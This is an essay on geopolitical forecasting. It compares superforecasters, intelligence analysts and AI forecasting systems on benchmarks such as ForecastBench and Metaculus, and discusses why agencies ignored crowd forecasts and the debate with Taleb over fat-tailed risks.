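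The models were more accurate than the average person and slightly less accurate than the best combination of people. They also tended to do well on different questions from the crowd, with a correlation of only 0.3 between the scores of the best model and those of the combined human forecasts. That is a reason to expect some benefit from combining them. If one source gives an event a probability of p₁ and another gives it p₂, the Brier score of the forecast halfway between them is

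(score of p₁ + score of p₂)/2 − (p₁ − p₂)²/2.

Suppose a model's forecast is 60%, a crowd's is 80%, and the event happens. Their scores are 0.32 and 0.08, which average 0.20. The halfway forecast of 70% scores 0.18, which is better than that average but worse than the crowd alone. Over many questions, the halfway forecast beats the better source only if the gap between the two sources' average scores is smaller than the average squared difference between their forecasts. If the forecasts always differ by 20 percentage points, the gap must be below 0.04. When the gap is more than twice that limit, giving the weaker source any fixed weight makes the forecast worse.

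SAGE's models were more useful for covering many questions with few people. When Benjamin and colleagues deleted some of the human forecasts to simulate a shortage of volunteers, accuracy fell less if the models were included. The rules also put the models at a disadvantage by requiring automatic forecasts and sometimes giving the teams only a couple of hours to prepare for a new source of data.

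More elaborate machine learning does not necessarily improve on the Good Judgment Project's original formulas. In *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, Martin (2026) used 694,442 of the project's forecasts to try to predict outcomes from features such as a forecaster's record and distance from the crowd. He tested logistic regression, a standard statistical model, and Bayesian networks, which represent how variables depend on one another. Neither did as well as a crowd forecast that was only weighted and extremized. Martin thought the networks probably lost information because he had to sort continuous numbers into categories.

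Computer science has been more helpful in analyzing forecasters' written explanations. For *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, including Tetlock, listed sixty reasoning patterns, mostly from research on judgment, such as using statistics from past cases and oversimplifying a complex situation. They then used a language model to search for these patterns in more than 55,000 explanations from the ACE tournament. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.51 with forecasters' accuracy, compared with 0.39 for older methods of text analysis. The scores were better at identifying weak forecasters than at identifying the very best.

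Human readers had also rated some of the explanations during the tournament. They strongly favoured long ones, although length was almost unrelated to a forecast's accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues found that the language model's scores could improve the crowd's combined forecast, a good example of useful work by psychology and computer science together. However, this result supports only combining methods, because no group from a single discipline attempted the same task for comparison.

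In *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2024), Mellers, McCoy, Lu and Tetlock argued that geopolitics is difficult for algorithms because much of the evidence is hard to measure and it is often unclear which past cases are comparable. They thought algorithms were essential for combining people's forecasts, analysing why forecasters differ, and supplying predictions to hybrid systems. But they doubted that people would hand control to algorithms any time soon, and did not think people should.

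Language models soon offered a different kind of help, by discussing questions with forecasters. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park, Karger and Tetlock gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant. They instructed one group's assistant to reason like a superforecaster and another's to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group got a weaker model that would not give forecasts. Both stronger assistants improved accuracy, by between 24% and 28%.

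Deliberately bad advice helped about as much as good advice, which is odd. When the researchers left out one unusual question, the good assistant's benefit rose to 41% and the bad one's to 29%, but they had not planned that analysis. Perhaps any capable assistant helps people by supplying facts or making them think longer. The experiment shows that people can forecast better with AI, but not which part of the conversation helps.

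### AI systems against superforecasters

By 2026, AI systems working without human help could forecast about as well as elite humans. ForecastBench, the main public comparison, uses questions about events that have not happened yet. The research group Epoch AI points out that a system therefore cannot have seen the answers in training. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and a computer generates the others from data series such as stock prices and counts of armed conflicts.

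In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from the company Cassi AI, with systems from xAI and Google DeepMind close behind. Cassi's system searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to produce the final probability. It was the first named system to rank above the median superforecaster forecast on the market questions, which more often require judgment about unique events.

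ForecastBench uses an index from 0 to 100 on which higher scores are better, whereas lower Brier scores are better. On April 13, superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By August 11, Cassi's system was ahead by 76.6 to 75.6, according to Dominus (2026) in *The Copier Line*. Across all questions, the superforecaster median was still first at 69.3 when Lightning Rod, an AI company, described the leaderboard in an undated post.

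The superforecasters could not have become worse between April and August, because they had made no forecasts for the benchmark since 2024. Their score can change only as more questions are settled and as the organisers adjust for the difficulty of questions that the humans never answered. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome, objected to this comparison with old forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that its estimate becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

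Another difficulty is that forecasters on ForecastBench can see the market price, which already combines many people's opinions, so an AI system that starts from the price still depends partly on people. Dominus calculated that copying the price would have scored 70.9 on the market questions in August. Cassi and the superforecasters both scored higher, but neither lead was statistically significant after correcting for the 527 forecasters on the list. If all 527 were only as good as the price, about 26 would still appear to beat it in an ordinary 5% test by luck. In June, Vaticinus Research (2026) had estimated in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* that general-purpose language models added almost no information to the price, while the superforecasters of 2024 added considerably more. That estimate comes from a little-known group and a single round of human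 forecasts.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids both problems by having AI systems and professionals forecast at the same time and hiding the professionals' answers. In spring 2026 it compared the combined forecasts of the ten best bots with those of ten professionals on 99 questions. The bots finished 1.25 points behind, on a scale where zero is a tie. In the second quarter of 2025 they had been 20 points behind. Wilson (2026) reported on December 1, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, that the gap in the summer 2026 tournament was 0.26 points. Neither of the 2026 gaps was statistically significant.

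AI systems have also done well in open competition. In August 2026, de Neufville reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that they held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first. A year earlier he had written that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thought they were close. He works with a company that builds such systems.

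The bots use several ideas that psychologists and statisticians had tested on people. Metaculus instructs its own bots to consider the time left, imagine how each outcome might come about, and give extra weight to the status quo. Combining forecasts still helps if the forecasters are good. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, far worse than the team of ten. A programmer can apply all of these methods without hiring a psychologist or a statistician. This is another reason to separate the value of the methods from the value of a mixed team.

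### Combining or replacing

ForecastBench and Metaculus rank people and machines separately, so their results do not directly show whether a combination would beat both, but they give some reason to expect it. When two sources are equally accurate but disagree, the forecast halfway between them has a better average Brier score than either. In the spring Metaculus tournament, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, while many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the two teams did not always agree. One source may be more accurate even when the result is statistically indistinguishable from a tie, but the gap would have to be fairly large before averaging stopped helping.

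How much adding human forecasts to AI forecasts would help depends on how much the two disagree, and the gain may not be worth the expense. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question. For a government that wants forecasts on hundreds of routine questions, using AI alone is already a reasonable choice. Paying for human forecasters as well makes more sense when a decision is important enough for a small gain in accuracy to matter, or when AI has not yet been tested on that kind of question. If AI's lead in accuracy grows, adding human forecasts could eventually make the combined forecast worse than AI's alone.

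## Do policy makers get estimates they can use?

Governments already employ analysts, so crowd forecasts are worth paying for only if they beat the analysts' forecasts. The data behind the usual claim that the project's superforecasters did so by about 30%, even though the analysts could read secret material, make a different comparison.

### Where the 30% comes from

In his Washington Post column *More Chatter Than Needed* (November 1, 2013), David Ignatius cited a participant in the project and wrote that the top forecasters did about 30% better than the average analyst with access to intercepts. New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) repeated the figure the following April in a story about a superforecaster who usually just searched Google.

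Later writers mostly credit the figure to a study by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA official who managed ACE, and his colleagues. They compared the Good Judgment Project with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, where analysts traded in points on a classified network. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who both work for the company Good Judgment, report in *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community* that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate over 139 questions from the fall of 2013 to the early summer of 2014. They note that fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when Ignatius published his column, so they don't know where he got his number.

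Goldstein's study had no group made up only of superforecasters. The project's winning formula combined forecasts from regular volunteers and superforecasters, gave more weight to people with good records, and then extremized the result. The analysts' forecast was a market price. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review for the research consultancy Arb, technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022) point out that the project's volunteers did about as well as the analysts when they also traded in a market. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. So much of the 34.7% probably came from the formula, and the analysts might have gained a good deal from it too. Goldstein's team also picked the winning formula after seeing the results, though several others came within 2% of it.

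The tie between the two markets is still remarkable, because a group with only the internet matched one with security clearances. But the classified market may not have captured what specialists know. In a comment on the Arb review, Christian Ruhl pointed out that analysts chose their own questions, so an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the ruble for fun.

### Crowds against written reports

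Policy makers normally receive written reports. In 2018 Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner, then both at the research organisation MITRE, took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports and put the same questions to the classified market. Because the reports used phrases such as "we cannot rule out", five experienced analysts read them and stated the probability they thought each report implied. These readings missed the outcome by 0.42 on average, compared with 0.30 for the market and 0.50 for always saying 50%.

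The psychologist David Mandel objected that the readers were mostly reporting their own opinions. They had given personal forecasts before opening each report, and the readers with the most accurate forecasts also produced the most accurate readings.

Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel’s (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, replied that two forecasts of the same events will resemble each other anyway. If someone guesses Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copies the forecast from a weather site, the two lists will be similar because summer is warmer on both. To allow for this, Lehner and Stastny compared each person's readings with the other readers' opinions, which could not have biased that person. The correlation averaged 0.26, against 0.43 with the reader's own opinions. The squares of those correlations differ by about 0.12, so personal opinion would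 account for very roughly 12% of the variation in the readings.

That answers most of the charge of bias, although there were only five readers. It does not affect another of Mandel's findings, that the readers' own forecasts, made alone and without any crowd method, did not differ significantly in accuracy from the market's. The study is therefore better evidence against vague prose than for crowds. Two or more people read the reports for 83 of the questions, and on 22 of these their readings of the same report differed by at least 50 percentage points. But only four of the 15 events that the market rated at around 70% happened.

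### Why U.S. intelligence did not use the forecasts

The classified market opened in 2010 and gathered about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. One official estimated that finished intelligence reports cited it only 10 to 20 times in total. The agencies did circulate the Good Judgment Project's training module. But in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) found nobody who knew of any attempt to put prediction poll results into a finished report. The National Intelligence Council took over the market for a while, then handed it back to IARPA, which decided that running a permanent service was outside its research mission. Funding ran out in 2020.

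Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew the programs. Sixty percent brought up bureaucratic politics, 56% decision makers' lack of interest, and 48% a failure to appreciate how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8% mentioned that the tools were hard to use, and 8% that people distrusted methods they couldn't follow. One analyst had assumed the market was for "people who were bored". Another interviewee thought middle managers feared a record of their mistakes. Fear of blame seems to have helped prevent the adoption of scoring, which Mellers and Tetlock had proposed in 2011 as a way out of the cycle of blame.

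These percentages are less reliable than they look. The interviewers asked how to get new forecasting programs past the research stage and sorted the answers into five explanations chosen in advance. They counted an explanation if any one of the three researchers thought it applied. They also found many interviewees through earlier forecasting projects.

Most interviewees who complained about lack of interest thought one powerful sponsor could fix it. Analysts would have a reason to supply the crowd's forecast if a senior official asked to see it, or if it appeared in the President's Daily Brief. Sixty percent of the interviewees would require analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Opponents expected analysts to treat such a rule as a formality.

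According to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, the American competitions inspired Britain's government to set up its own tournament, the Cosmic Bazaar, which ranks users by accuracy. Such efforts were still needed in 2025. Friedman (*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, 2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgments by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, though Friedman thought these faults could be corrected. AI systems that forecast about as well as superforecasters can now supply probabilities cheaply, but hardly any of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed had complained that forecasts were too hard to get.

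### Questions that can be scored and questions that matter

Some of the lack of interest may be reasonable. One interviewee said that most high-stakes choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Another thought the forecasting tools made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful."

Questions that can be settled soon and clearly are seldom the ones that worry a president most. For example, forecasters can be scored on whether ships will exchange fire in the South China Sea before December, but the president wants to know whether China and the United States are heading for war, and a forecast on that question can't be scored in time to be useful.

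Mellers and Tetlock's remedy is to ask a cluster of short-run questions that each bear on the larger one. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, describe small clashes at sea as potential early-warning indicators of a much bigger conflict. Suppose an adviser puts the chance of war within ten years at 5%. She thinks a deadly clash this year is 60% likely if war is coming and 20% likely if it isn't. By Bayes's rule, a clash should raise her probability of war to

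(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 14%,

and a quiet year should lower it to about 3%.

A tournament can improve the forecast of the clash, but it cannot test the 60% and the 20%, which largely determine the final estimate, because there are too few great-power wars to learn from. Adding more indicators helps less than it seems if they all stem from the same dispute. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that tournaments are a poor fit for risks to humanity's survival, where feedback comes slowly and good short-run proxies are hard to find.

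### When the worst cases dominate

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, thinks the problem is more fundamental than the choice of questions. In 2022 he and two co-authors called the superforecasting program a "masquerade". *The Probability Conflation*, their later rejoinder (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023), presents the mathematics most clearly.

Let P(x) be the probability that a war kills more than x people, and let K be a threshold such as one million. A tournament asks for P(K). Somebody deciding how much to spend on prevention needs G, the expected number of deaths from wars above the threshold, which is

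G = K·P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity.

The term K·P(K) counts exactly K deaths for every such war, and the integral adds the deaths beyond K. In a fat-tailed distribution, where a few enormous events account for most of the harm, the integral can be much larger than K·P(K).

In the standard model of a fat tail, P(x) shrinks in proportion to 1/x^α, where a smaller α means a fatter tail. For α above 1, the formula then simplifies to G = K·P(K)·α/(α − 1). If two threats each have a 1% chance of killing more than a million people, the expected death toll from such events is 15,000 for a threat with an α of 3 and 110,000 for one with an α of 1.1. A forecaster who says 1% for both threats is equally right about both, and her Brier score does not measure the sevenfold difference in expected deaths.

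When α is 1 or less, the expected toll is infinite, and Taleb and colleagues put both pandemics and wars in that range. The real expected toll is finite, because no disaster can kill more people than are alive, but it depends heavily on the very worst cases, and too few of those have occurred to give a reliable estimate.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers had replied to the original attack that their program never tried to estimate such tails. IARPA's questions had left out rare catastrophes. They saw the two approaches as complementary and again used signal detection theory to explain why. Forecasters supply the skill, and policy makers decide how many false alarms to accept. In their illustration, a superforecaster who catches half of the real threats also raises false alarms in 16% of harmless cases, compared with 31% for a regular forecaster.

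Mellers and Tetlock's own figures also show that forecasting skill helps little when a policy maker wants to miss almost no threats. To catch 99% of them, the superforecaster has to raise the alarm in 90% of harmless cases and the regular forecaster in 96%. When threats are rare, a larger share of alarms are false. If only one case in a hundred is a real threat, about 97% of the superforecaster's alarms will be false even at the 16% setting.

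Taleb and colleagues show that the probability of crossing a threshold, P(K), is a poor measure of expected harm, G. But they overreach when they conclude that skill at predicting P(K) "provides no information" about G, because G is by definition P(K) multiplied by the average size of the events above the threshold. If the chance of a pandemic rises from 1% to 10% and the likely size of a pandemic stays the same, the expected harm rises tenfold. Taleb and colleagues would answer that the size may change too, since big events can become rarer but worse. That is a good reason to estimate size as well, but it doesn't justify ignoring the probability.

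Each side also chose an example that suited its argument. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers asked what a prudent president would have done in the fall of 2019 if early warnings had raised his estimate of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. Taleb and colleagues asked whether anyone would act differently if the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea rose from 15% to 17%. That increase probably wouldn't change a decision unless it was already very close.

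The 2022 reply is strongest on priorities. A government can't prepare for every imaginable catastrophe, and when it ranks threats it relies on probabilities, whether or not it states them. If it refused to judge which scenarios were likely, anyone with a frightening enough scenario could block genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. But Tetlock and his co-authors said that nobody had tested whether their methods improve estimates of rare disasters, and that there were sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit to fall toward zero as events become rarer.

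### Distant risks and stubborn disagreements

Tetlock and three colleagues provided a little evidence about longer horizons in 2024, when they published an analysis of forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997. The experts forecast the spread of nuclear weapons and changes in national borders 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists were more accurate than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster on borders as the horizon lengthened. Both topics were relatively easy to forecast because they change slowly. Forecasts 25 years ahead on a wider range of topics would probably have been less accurate.

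Tournaments might make people argue more sensibly about the largest questions, even if they can't settle them. A pundit whose prediction fails can say that the event almost happened or is still coming. Tetlock and colleagues argued in 2014 that tournaments would let people compare the track records of opposing camps much more precisely. Mellers, Tetlock and Hal Arkes later studied whether forecasting also makes forecasters more moderate. Their abstract, posted on Marginal Revolution as *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018), illustrates the usual style of debate with the claim that Donald Trump would either start a ruinous trade war or save American factory workers.

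In Mellers and Tetlock's two-year tournament on U.S. domestic events, active participants had less polarized policy preferences than non-forecasters, according to a summary by Good Judgment. They also described their own politics as more moderate and saw the other side as more moderate. This is encouraging, but people who keep forecasting for two years may be unusually open to compromise, and more moderate survey answers don't by themselves settle policy disputes.

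In a harder test in 2022, superforecasters and subject specialists spent four months forecasting threats to humanity and trying to persuade each other. Tetlock, Ezra Karger and three colleagues reported the results in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025). The specialists' median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 1%. The gap was proportionally larger for extinction caused by AI, at 3% and 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, so scoring their near-term forecasts will do little to show who is right.

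Josh Rosenberg, Karger, Tetlock and others then tried adversarial collaboration, the method Mellers and Tetlock had recommended to politicians in 2011. They brought together people worried about AI and sceptics, and asked them to find questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 20%, and the sceptics put it at about 0.1%. Weeks of discussion barely changed either number. By the participants' own estimates, learning the answer to one of the best short-run questions they found would narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.
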